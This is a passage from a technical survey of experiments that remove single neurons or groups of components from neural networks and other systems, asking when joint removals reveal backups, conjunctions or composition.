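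Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that such patterns are related to function. They studied a GPT-2 circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. The connections Chen and colleagues classified as AND mostly joined components with different functions, while those they classified as OR came almost exclusively from components with the same function. This is what one would expect if conjunctions combine different pieces of information and backups duplicate a single one. However, the evidence covers only one task in one small model, and the functional labels came from people who had studied the circuit by hand.

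Testing for reuse requires removing the wheel group on pictures of buses as well, even if wheels and windows show a clean conjunction pattern.

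## Tests on systems whose structure is known

An unexpected interaction in an ordinary classifier could come from the network or from a flaw in the method, and there is no known structure to check the result against. Some researchers have therefore intervened on systems whose structure they knew beforehand. In some cases they knew every component of the design. In others they only designed the task so that each answer has known parts, and the trained network could still reach the answer without using those parts.

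### Pairs of pictures

To train their composite-image network, Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a dataset in which each class has two known parts. They chose 10 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and combined them into 20 pairs, such as a tabby with pajamas or a sports car with a loafer. Each pair is one class, with 3,000 training images. To make an image, they shrank one photograph from each category in the pair to 100 × 100 pixels and placed both on a plain background of 300 × 300 pixels. They then fine-tuned InceptionV1, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, on CatFish. Each category belongs to four classes on average, so the network could detect tabbies once and use the result in every tabby class.

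To find the neurons for one category, they used a procedure called cross-layer attribution. For "tabby", they took 25 images with a tabby in both patches and searched the last three layers of the network:

1. For each neuron *m* in one layer and each neuron *n* in the next, they multiplied the size of *m*'s activation by the gradient of *n*'s overall activity with respect to *m*. They averaged the product over the images to get a score for the pair.
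2. In the first of the three layers, they selected the *k* neurons with the highest total scores over the whole next layer.
3. In each later layer, they selected the *k* neurons with the highest total scores from the neurons already selected one layer earlier.
4. They then went back through the layers and reselected the *k* neurons in each with the highest total scores to the neurons selected one layer later, and went forward again as in step 3. They repeated this until the selection stopped changing.

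A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 gets a score of 2, while a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 gets 0.1. The procedure therefore leaves out neurons that are very active but hardly affect the next layer. The choice of *k* matters little unless *k* is very small. When Rajaram and colleagues increased *k* in small steps, at least 85 percent of the neurons in either of two successive groups were in both.

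They removed a group by edge pruning, which cuts connections instead of silencing neurons outright. They first ran the image through the intact network and stored all the activations. Then they set the tabby neurons in the first layer to zero and recalculated the second layer. They kept the new values for the second layer's tabby neurons, restored the stored values for its other neurons, and ran the rest of the network from this mixture. This blocks only the signals from tabby neurons in the first layer to tabby neurons in the second, whereas under ordinary ablation every later neuron would respond to the loss.

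Removing a category's group lowered accuracy on the classes that contain the category. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, because the network no longer misclassified their images as classes with the removed category. For tabby groups, the probability of the correct class fell gradually as the group size *k* increased.

The errors are more informative than the loss of accuracy. When Rajaram and colleagues removed the sports car group and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, the network gave roughly equal probabilities to all the classes that contain a loafer, such as loafer with pajamas and loafer with shopping cart. It kept the information about the loafer without the sports car group, as it must if the parts are separable.

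This result also hints at how the network combines the parts. If the only evidence for each class came from a neuron that computes a strict conjunction of its two parts, then without the sports car signal, the neuron for sports car with loafer would fall to zero like the other 19, and the probability would spread over all 20 classes. If the network instead adds to a class's score for each matching part, the loafer classes would keep the loafer part of their score and tie for first place. The observed pattern fits addition much better than strict conjunction. It would also fit a neuron with a weaker threshold that responds somewhat to a loafer alone.

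Rajaram and colleagues then applied cross-layer attribution to whole classes. They selected 2*k* neurons per layer for "tabby with pajamas" and compared them with the union of the tabby group and the pajama group, each with *k* neurons per layer. The two sets overlapped heavily. The groups for tabby with pajamas and tabby with joystick, for example, share five tabby neurons. The researchers take such overlaps as a sign that the circuits for the parts directly compose to form the circuits for the classes.

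However, the paper reports removing only one part at a time, so its claim of direct composition rests on reuse and overlap, not on a measured interaction. The overlap would be high whether the network added the evidence for the two parts or required both at once, because the same part neurons would be involved either way. Some overlap is also expected because the class images contain both parts, so neurons that respond to tabbies or pajamas will be active on them.

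The margin against a fixed rival would measure the interaction better than accuracy would. As in the example with animals and objects, accuracy would be strongly sub-additive even if the network only adds points.

In edge pruning, removing the tabby group cuts the connections between tabby neurons, and removing the pajama group cuts those between pajama neurons. Merging the two groups before pruning would also cut the connections between tabby and pajama neurons, which neither single removal cuts. These extra cuts could make the joint effect larger than the sum of the two single effects, so the joint removal should cut only the two original sets of connections.

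The same researchers tried their method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They showed it photographs of red and green traffic lights overlaid with text that named the wrong color, and CLIP labeled only 3 percent correctly. They then located the neurons that respond to the text and removed them by cutting 6 percent of the connections in one layer, again removing only one of the two parts, the text and not the light. Accuracy rose to 87 percent. The information about the light was evidently present all along, but the text had overridden it.

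### Planted backups and conjunctions

To check how well experiments recover an interaction, a researcher needs pairs of components that are known to be backups or conjunctions. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built an artificial system of 24 components that contained both. The system is a fixed circuit that turns 12 random numbers into the probability of one of two classes. Its components have the following roles:

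- Three critical components each make a large contribution of their own.
- Three backup pairs each keep working as long as one member is left.
- Three complementary pairs each contribute only while both members are active, so they are conjunctions.
- Two further pairs consist of an active component and an idle duplicate that can replace it.
- Three components have weak effects, and two have none.

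Tomaszewski measured the effect of a removal as the average squared change in the output probability, divided by the variance of the intact system's output. Before the experiment, an audit of every version of the system confirmed that its components behaved as designed. In these systems, a positive interaction indicates backup and a negative one indicates a complementary pair, which is consistent with the theory.

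The experiment tested whether a learning program could work out these relations from a limited number of removals. The program received the effects of all 24 single removals, 56 of the 276 possible joint removals of two components, and eight replacements of one component by another. It then had to predict the effects of other joint removals. In each of 20 versions of the system, the removals withheld for this test included at least one backup pair and one complementary pair.

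The program recovered the sign of the interaction for 58 of the 60 backup pairs, but for only 18.3 percent of the complementary pairs. The sign is probably an easy test for backup pairs, because their single effects are close to zero and almost any noticeable predicted joint effect makes the interaction positive. Average precision is a stricter test. It measures how close the true pairs come to the top of a ranked list, and equals 1 if they occupy the top places. The program scored 0.54 for backup pairs and 0.016 for complementary pairs. A rule that adds the single effects scored 0.011 on both, which is the share of true pairs in the list (3 out of 276).

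Tomaszewski doesn't know why the complementary pairs were so much harder, and suggests the cause could be how the program represented the components, the choice of removals, or the type of predictor. The failure concerns prediction, and an experimenter who removed a complementary pair and each of its members separately would still find the negative interaction. But nobody can test every pair in a large network, and this result suggests that conjunctions may be harder than backups to infer from the pairs tested.

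The average prediction error hid this problem. Over all the test removals, adding the single effects gave an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the learning program. Adding did well because only six of the 276 pairs had a planted interaction and most of the others were nearly additive. On the backup and complementary pairs deliberately kept back for the test, adding had an error of 0.054 and the program had an error of 0.028. A method can therefore predict joint effects well on average and still miss every interaction of interest.

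In a related experiment, the program chose which of six pairs to switch off to do the least damage. Tomaszewski scored each choice from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst. When the choice depended on backups, the program scored 0.01 and adding the single effects scored 0.33. Addition fails here because switching off either member of a backup pair on its own looks harmless, so switching off both seems safe. On ordinary pairs, addition scored 0.01 and the program scored 0.21. When the choice depended on complementary pairs, both did badly, with addition scoring 0.52 and the program 0.56.

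In a third experiment, again on this kind of system, increasing the number of joint removals from 4 to 56 reduced the program's average error from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing the removals by a rule that favored components with similar connections, correlated activity and large single effects was no better than choosing at random.

The squared measure can create an interaction even when the changes in probability simply add. Suppose removing A changes the probability by *d*_A on some input, removing B changes it by *d*_B, and removing both changes it by *d*_A + *d*_B. The square of the sum contains the extra term 2*d*_A*d*_B. If removing either one lowers the probability by 0.1 on every input, and removing both lowers it by 0.2, the squared effects are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. The interaction is then +0.02 before dividing by the variance, which looks like backup. The extra term averages to zero if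 the two changes are unrelated and each has an average of zero. Most pairs in Tomaszewski's system were nearly additive, which suggests that the term was usually small there. But two neuron groups in an image classifier that both support "car" would often lower the same probability on the same images, so the term could be larger.

### Parity tasks and entangled neurons

Tomaszewski's components had separate roles by design, but training doesn't necessarily separate roles this way. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on a task whose parts are completely known, then tried to separate the neurons responsible for different parts.

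The task, compositional multitask sparse parity, uses strings of zeros and ones. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A few control bits at the start of the string indicate which sets of the remaining bits count. For example, control bit 0 might select three bits with the values 1, 0, 1, which have parity 0, and control bit 1 might select three others with the values 1, 1, 1, which have parity 1. If both control bits are on, the right answer is the parity of all six selected bits, which is 1 because they contain five ones. The network could also get this answer by computing the two smaller parities, 0 and 1, and then taking the parity of those. The task therefore has parts that occur both alone and in combination, and a general rule for combining them.

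Training results suggest that networks benefit from this structure. In one version, each part was the parity of 4 bits and the combined task was the parity of 16. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) on both the parts and the combined task, and 27 of 40 learned the combined task within two billion examples, compared with none of 40 trained on the combined task alone. They suggest that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the combined task from the mixed training, though more slowly, and these had no second hidden layer to combine the small parities. Training on the parts must therefore also help in some other way, and learning the combined task is not enough to show that a network composes the parts.

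For the removal experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of tasks. One family consisted of parts 0, 1 and 2 and their combination, and the other consisted of parts 3, 4 and 5 and their combination. The families used different bits, so a network could in principle have solved each with a separate set of neurons.

The researchers removed each neuron alone and measured how much the error on the first combined task changed. Then they deleted neurons in order, starting with those that had the smallest effect. Accuracy on the first combined task usually fell quickly, whereas a network that kept the families separate would have lost the second family and kept the first intact. Another 1,000 steps of training on the first combined task could restore accuracy. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so some of the original mechanism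 must have survived. But when the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first combined task, further training could often partly restore the second too. Some neurons had large effects on most of the tasks, including tasks from both families.

The amount of entanglement varied a lot between networks that differed only in width or random seed. In some, pruning for the first family eliminated the second. The same task can therefore produce separable neurons in one network and entangled neurons in another, so a result from one trained network may not hold for others.

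The order of deletion may account for some of the damage. If two neurons back each other up, deleting either one alone has little effect, so the procedure deletes both early and loses what they jointly provided. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their method is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate the tasks better.

The researchers did obtain a clean separation by first training the network for another 10,000 steps on the first combined task, with a penalty equal to the sum of the lengths of all the neurons' weight vectors. This penalty, called group lasso, pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron toward zero together. Afterwards the network had far fewer connections. The researchers could delete more neurons without harming the first combined task, and no matter how many they deleted, the remaining network could not recover the second. This method is useful for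 making a specialized network, but the separation was partly a product of the extra training, so it is not evidence that the original network had two separate groups of neurons.

This kind of entanglement complicates joint removal. If the experimenter selects a group of neurons with large effects for each family, the two groups will overlap. Assigning each shared neuron to only one group removes the overlap, but then neither group contains all the neurons that its family depends on.

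Even with perfectly separate groups, parity would be a poor test of composition. Michaud and colleagues did not compare joint effects with sums of single effects, but the result is predictable. If each small parity is written as +1 or −1, the combined answer is their product. Replacing any factor with 0 makes the product 0, which reduces the network to guessing. Replacing a second factor has no further effect. Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent in each case, so the interaction between any two parts is −50 points. "Conjunction" is the right label, because the network needs all the parts, but damage to any other component that the answer depends on would produce the same numbers.

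### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari game console. Engineers deliberately built this chip from reusable parts, and its structure is known at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders that sum single bits, and these form a larger adder inside a unit that does arithmetic for every program. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip down to individual transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviors".

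One of Jonas and Kording's methods was the lesion study, in which researchers infer a part's function from what fails when it is damaged. They damaged each of the 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They counted a game as disabled if the processor failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
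| No game lost | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. Because one game's startup code happens to depend on an operation that another's doesn't need, a researcher who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that some of the transistors are for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording expect that such findings would not generalize to other games.

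The study included no joint lesions, but the counts let us predict their effects for most of the transistors that mattered. If damaging either of two transistors stops every game, damaging both will too, unless the second fault happens to repair the first. The two single effects and the joint effect are then all 1, as in a conjunction. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs form more than 1.2 million pairs, and nearly all of them would show this pattern. A few of these pairs belong to the same logic gate, but most are from unrelated parts of the chip. Joint lesions would therefore identify more than a million "conjunctions" in a system that really is compositional, but reveal almost nothing about how it is composed.

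The results for the 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect are just as ambiguous. Some of these transistors might have backups, some might serve functions that the first frame doesn't require, and some might make no difference when they are permanently on. Joint lesions could reveal the backups, but there are more than 1.2 million pairs to test.

Jonas and Kording largely agree with the objection that games are a bad choice of behavior. They write that lesions would be much more meaningful if the experimenter could control exactly which code the processor was running, for example by having it repeat one mathematical operation. They add that someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could look for them directly. The corresponding experiment in an image classifier would use images that differ in one known part and measure the activation of a neuron thought to combine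 the parts, rather than overall accuracy.

Another objection is that brains, unlike processors, are noisy, can reorganize after damage, and evolved instead of being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that most of them should make the processor easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment. A trained classifier shares the last two advantages. However, nobody designed it around named parts, so the objection that artificial systems with known structure are unrepresentative applies to classifiers as well as brains.

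### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long inferred the structure of the mind from patterns of damage. If one patient performs much better on task 1 than on task 2, and another shows the reverse, the two form a double dissociation. The traditional interpretation is that the tasks depend on separate modules and that each patient has lost a different one. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and invented words, but only 47 percent of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers took this to mean that the brain has one module for rules and another for known words.

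A double dissociation compares the effects of two single lesions on two tasks. Because it involves no joint damage, it is evidence about whether parts are separable, not about how they combine. The CatFish experiment uses the same logic. Removing a category's group harms the classes with that category and spares the rest.

Some double dissociations are easy to explain without modules. Suppose two tasks depend on one shared resource, but performance on task 1 falls more steeply as the resource shrinks. A patient with mild damage might score 80 percent on task 1 and 60 percent on task 2, while a patient with severe damage scores 20 and 40. Each patient does better on a different task, yet the first patient is better than the second at both. Bullinaria calls this a resource artifact and requires a stronger pattern, in which each patient also outperforms the other on one task. The stronger pattern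 also holds under any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order, because it compares the two patients only within the same task.

In *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) challenged the inference with a network that he described as having no separable components. The network pronounces written words by way of their meaning. It produced a double dissociation between concrete words, such as "tart", and abstract words, such as "tact". Real patients show the strong pattern. According to Bullinaria, patient PW read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract words, while patient CAV read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract words.

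*Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991), an earlier report on the same network, describes its design. The network's vocabulary was 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with small layers of 10 units in between. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units over several rounds to correct errors in the pattern of meaning. The only built-in difference between the two types of word was the number of features, which averaged 18.2 for concrete words and 4.7 for abstract words.

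Plaut and Shallice removed random connections from five places in the part of the network that leads from letters to meaning, making 50 different lesions at each place and severity. Across all the lesions, the network read 55 percent of concrete words and 49 percent of abstract words correctly. The advantage for concrete words came almost entirely from damage to the direct pathway from letters to meaning. When they removed 50 or 70 percent of the connections to or from the clean-up units, the network read abstract words better than concrete ones.

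The explanation is the number of meaning units each word activates. A concrete word activates many, so the clean-up units can repair its meaning even when the direct pathway delivers a poor version. An abstract word activates too few to get much help and depends mainly on the direct pathway, so damage to that pathway harms abstract words more. Mild or moderate damage to the clean-up pathway harms both types about equally. Severe damage to it removes the support that most concrete words rely on, while the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words alone.

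Bullinaria replies that this is mostly a dispute about the word "module". The direct and clean-up pathways contribute to the two types of word to different degrees, and one could call them modules. The two places in the network clearly have different functions, so the double dissociation did reveal a real difference. But the traditional inference would have been that the network has one module for concrete words and another for abstract words, and it has neither. Similarly, a group of neurons in CatFish that matters only for tabby classes is specialized in some way, but it isn't necessarily where the network represents tabbies.

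Plaut also warns against drawing conclusions from single patients, because lesions of the same size can have different effects. The warning applies to random removal in general. If a researcher makes 50 random lesions and reports only the two most extreme, those two may show a double dissociation even if the average lesion harms both tasks equally. Choosing neuron groups after looking at the results creates the same risk.

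Bullinaria objects that many artificial double dissociations come from networks that are too small. Each output unit adds up positive and negative contributions from the previous layer, and in a small network a single contribution can exceed the total. If contributions of +5 and −3 give a total of 2, removing the first leaves −3 and reverses the output. Each hidden unit then acts almost like a separate module, and random damage can produce dissociations in any direction. In one of Bullinaria's tasks, many contributions exceeded the total with 30 hidden units, but very few did with 100. Avoiding the problem took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly required.

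In earlier work with Nick Chater, Bullinaria found that the apparent double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, leaving a single dissociation in which items that followed a regular pattern survived more damage than exceptions did. This happens because training on one regular item also strengthens the others, so regular items end up further from the threshold at which the answer becomes wrong. Frequent items have the same advantage over rare ones. But Bullinaria also reports that even a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent exceptions and rare regular items, because frequency and regularity then have opposing effects and the balance between them depends on the type of damage.

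Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that even in a modular system, double dissociations will typically not reveal the modules. Chater concludes that double dissociation can't be a general method for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence against a model that can't reproduce it. For instance, patients who can still read real words but not invented ones are hard to explain with some network models of reading.

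## Removing one, two or many neurons from image classifiers

The best-known experiments on removing neurons from ordinary image classifiers date from 2018 to 2022. Most researchers wanted to know how much a network depends on single neurons, and they removed groups largely because removing one had so little effect. They were rarely interested mainly in joint effects, but their results can still be used to look for interactions.

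### Random groups and selective neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed neurons from three kinds of network: a small dense network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set more and more neurons to zero, in ten random orders, and measured accuracy along the way. The resulting curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance.

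The shape of such a curve is evidence about joint effects. If neurons' effects were additive, removing a random third of them would cause a third of the total loss on average, and the averaged curve would be a straight line. A curve that stays flat and then drops means that removing a large group does more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each member alone.

Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step. The fraction was 10, 20 or 30 percent, and removing neurons up to that fraction after training lowered accuracy very little. If the effects of removing neurons were additive, a network whose accuracy falls from 100 to 10 percent when every neuron is removed would lose 27 points when 30 percent are removed.

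Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorize, began to fail soon after the fraction of neurons removed exceeded the dropout fraction. Networks trained on correct labels held up much better. Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a memorizing network to copy information into several neurons, with just enough copies to survive the usual dropout. Accuracy curves can't distinguish this form of backup from another possibility, that training with dropout produces margins large enough to survive the removal of 30 percent of the evidence, even if the effects on the margin are additive.

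In the same study's CIFAR-10 networks, replacing activations with their averages did more damage than replacing them with zero, which is surprising because averages are supposed to be less disruptive. A likely reason is that many ReLU neurons output zero on most images, so the average partly switches them on where they should be off.

The finding that drew the most attention was about class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues measured a neuron's selectivity by taking its average activation on the class that activates it most, subtracting its average on all other classes, and dividing by the sum of the two averages. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then compared this score with how much the network's loss rose when they removed the neuron. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in the MNIST network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more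 selective neurons tended to raise the loss less, mainly because of a trend in the early layers. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons that don't obviously respond to one class more than others.

### Small overall losses and large losses for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides most of what a single neuron does. They found a neuron that responds to beds in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23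 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

Removing other neurons also had large effects, as it did with the bed neuron. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls reduced performance on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron reduced performance on at least one class by more than 10 points. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the three classes most harmed by removing a wheel neuron all had wheels as an important part. This is the kind of evidence needed to show reuse, since one neuron for a part supports several wholes.

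The largest of 365 class losses will be substantial partly by luck. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of many neurons, and removed one coordinate at a time. The largest class losses were smaller than those from removing real neurons, so luck can't explain the whole result.

Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, accepted that selectivity predicts the largest class loss, but pointed out that the correlation is weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons are critical for a class, but many are unimportant. Meta AI (2020) later trained networks to have less selective neurons and found that they performed about as well as before, and sometimes better. Networks trained to have more selective neurons performed worse. These results show that a network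 can do without selective neurons, but a network that has them may still use them.

The dispute matters for joint removal. Suppose two bed neurons can each compensate for the loss of the other, so that removing either one leaves accuracy on "bedroom" unchanged but removing both lowers it by 60 points. The interaction in overall accuracy would be 0.16 points, which few experimenters would notice.

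### A class's most important neurons

Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of neurons with a greedy procedure. At each step they removed the neuron whose loss most reduced accuracy on the chosen class, given the neurons already removed. Averaged over the classes, removing five neurons reduced class accuracy by about 28 percent, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40 percent. Removing random sets of neurons had a negligible effect. Because the procedure measures each neuron again after every removal, it can find a backup neuron that a fixed ranking by single effects would miss, since removing that neuron alone from the intact network has no effect.

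In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they made a fixed ranking of the neurons by how much removing each one alone changed accuracy on the training images, then measured the effect of removing neurons together on other images. Using separate images keeps neurons that ranked high by chance from inflating the joint effect. Accuracy here is for telling the class from all others, where chance is 50 percent.

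The four most important neurons for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's top 20 neurons lowered average accuracy to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

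The ski resort numbers allow a rough calculation of an interaction. Let A be the top 20 neurons and B the other 492. Their single effects are 27.9 and 3.7 points, which add up to 31.6. Removing all 512 neurons would make the network's output the same for every image, so accuracy would be 50 percent and the joint effect would be 31.4 points. The interaction is therefore −0.2 points. This near-additivity is only weak evidence about how the two groups work together, because removing A alone had already brought accuracy to within 3.5 points of chance, leaving almost no accuracy for B to affect.

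Bau and colleagues found that removing the four neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees together lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 17.4 points. They compared this loss with the effect of removing unimportant neurons, which establishes that the four neurons matter for ski resorts. It doesn't show whether the four interact, because a network that adds up evidence and a network that requires several parts at once could both lose that much. Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the four single losses would be more useful for answering that question.

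Neurons that were among the four most important for many classes matched visual concepts better than neurons that mattered for only one class or none. This is some evidence of reuse, because it suggests that concept-like neurons tend to matter for several classes, as the parts of a compositional system should.

The same researchers found a clearer case of context dependence in an image generator. They set 20 neurons associated with doors to high values at one location in a picture of a church. A door often appeared if the location was on a building, especially where there was already a window, but almost never if the location was in a tree or the sky. The effect of switching on the door neurons evidently depends on what the rest of the network is representing there.

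### Pairs of neurons in a digit classifier

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared the effect of removing two neurons together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Their network for MNIST digits had 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons and an output for each digit. It classified 94.64 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly. They removed a neuron from the first hidden layer by setting its incoming weights to zero, which makes its activation zero because the network has no biases.

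| Neuron removed | Overall loss in points | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose more than 80 points each, 6 and 8 about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly some forms of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Neurons 11, 13 and 18 mattered as little as neuron 6. Meyes and colleagues found that the more a neuron's incoming weights had changed during training, the more removing it tended to hurt performance, and they confirmed this trend in 20 further networks. The digits whose classification depended most on particular neurons differed from network to network.

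They then removed pairs of neurons from the same layer and looked for joint effects larger than the sum of the individual effects. Neurons 4 and 16 had the largest excess. For more than half of all sixes, the network was still correct after losing either neuron 12 or neuron 19 alone, but wrong after losing both. Accuracy on fives rose by 3.14 points without neuron 5, by 0.45 without neuron 10, and by 5.16 without both. MNIST's test set has 892 fives, so these gains correspond to 28, 4 and 46 images, and the joint gain exceeds the sum of the individual gains by 14 images.

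Meyes and colleagues interpret the excesses as redundancy. In their account, two neurons represent the same features, so the network can still recognize a digit when one is removed, but not when both are.

The paper describes only three of the 190 possible pairs, at least one of them chosen for its large excess. The single effects in the table also show that an excess can't be the general rule for larger groups in this network. The losses for neurons 12, 3, 20 and 19 add up to 96.1 points, but accuracy can fall by at most 94.64 points, so removing all four together must reduce it by less than the sum. The same is true for removing the whole layer, which would leave every logit at zero and accuracy at about 10 percent.

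The improvement on fives also makes the results harder to interpret. If *E* is the drop in accuracy, as in the formula for the interaction, the two single effects are −3.14 and −0.45 points, the joint effect is −5.16, and the interaction is −1.57. The joint effect is larger in size than the sum of the single effects, but the interaction is negative, as it would be for a conjunction. For a five that only the joint removal corrects, either neuron alone is enough to keep the answer wrong, so if this is backup, it preserves an error.

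### Backup or a threshold

Alternatively, the two neurons' effects on the margin may simply add up. Accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero, and only removing both neurons may move it that far. This could also explain the gain on fives. If a misclassified five has a margin of −1.5 and removing either neuron raises it by 1, removing one leaves the margin at −0.5, which is still wrong, while removing both raises it to 0.5, which is correct.

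Some of the published numbers favor this explanation for neurons 12 and 19. Removing neuron 12 alone lowered accuracy on sixes by about 30 points, a drop that strict backup would have prevented. Many of the sixes that the classifier still got right had probably lost part of their margin, so a modest further loss could have changed the answer. Partial backup is still possible, and for neurons 4 and 16 the published numbers don't favor either explanation.

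Measuring the margin, which is the logit for 6 minus the logit for a fixed rival, would settle the question. The experimenter would record it for every six in the test set with the intact network, without neuron 12, without neuron 19, and without both. If the threshold explains the result, the joint drop in the margin will be close to the sum of the single drops, for example a joint drop of 5 and single drops of 3 and 2. If the neurons are backups, the joint drop will be large and the single drops small, for example a joint drop of 5 and single drops of 0.2 and 0.1. The calculation should include all the sixes, because using only those misclassified after the joint removal would select images with unusually large joint drops.

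This experiment would take very little compute. It would require 211 passes through the test set, one for the intact network, 20 for single removals and 190 for pairs, and would show the distribution of interactions over all pairs instead of three examples.

In such a small network, the experimenter could even find the cause of an interaction. An interaction in the margin has to come from later neurons that switch on or off between runs, and here the only candidates are the ten neurons of the second hidden layer. Suppose one of them supports the answer "5" and receives −1 from each of two first-layer neurons and a total of +0.5 from the others. Its input is −1.5, so it is off. Removing either of the two neurons raises the input to −0.5, which is still too low to switch it on. Removing both raises the input to 0.5, which switches it on and increases the logit for "5".

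This would be real backup, and it would appear in the margin of a six against a five. But the two first-layer neurons could still represent different features. One might detect a closed loop and the other a long curved stroke, either of which is enough to rule out a five. So even if the margins confirmed backup, we would need separate evidence that the neurons redundantly represent the same features, such as a comparison of the images that activate them.

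### Larger groups and retraining

Meyes and colleagues also removed neurons from VGG-19, a network with 16 convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in a layer, they removed that neuron and the ones with the most similar weights, in groups of 1, 5, 10 or 25 percent of the layer. Two of the later layers were much more sensitive than the rest, especially to the removal of 10 percent. In three earlier layers, removing 25 percent did much more damage than removing 10 percent. In another late layer, the larger removal made almost no difference. They attribute this to other neurons representing the same features.

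It is sensible to look for backups among similar neurons, but the results don't show that similarity matters because there were no random groups of the same size for comparison. Comparing the effects of removing 10 and 25 percent of neurons also can't replace comparing a joint effect with the sum of single effects. If removing either share of a layer's neurons has little effect, the layer may have backups, large margins, or many neurons that do nothing for the task.

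The researchers then retrained the damaged network. After they removed 25 percent of one of the two sensitive layers, a single pass through the training data brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest logits) back to within a point of its original value. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80 percent of the layer was gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. This shows that the remaining neurons can easily learn to do the work of the removed ones, but not that they were already backups in the intact network.

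Image classifiers do not always recover from losing neurons, even after retraining. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tested the removal of neurons from ten bands of weight size, followed by 20 passes of retraining, with ten random removals as controls. Two versions of the ResNet architecture recovered from the loss of any band except the top one, which left them at about 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level of chance. Most of the damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1 percent, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other parts of the top band. The damage from removing a large group can therefore come mostly from a few critical neurons rather than from a joint effect of the whole group.

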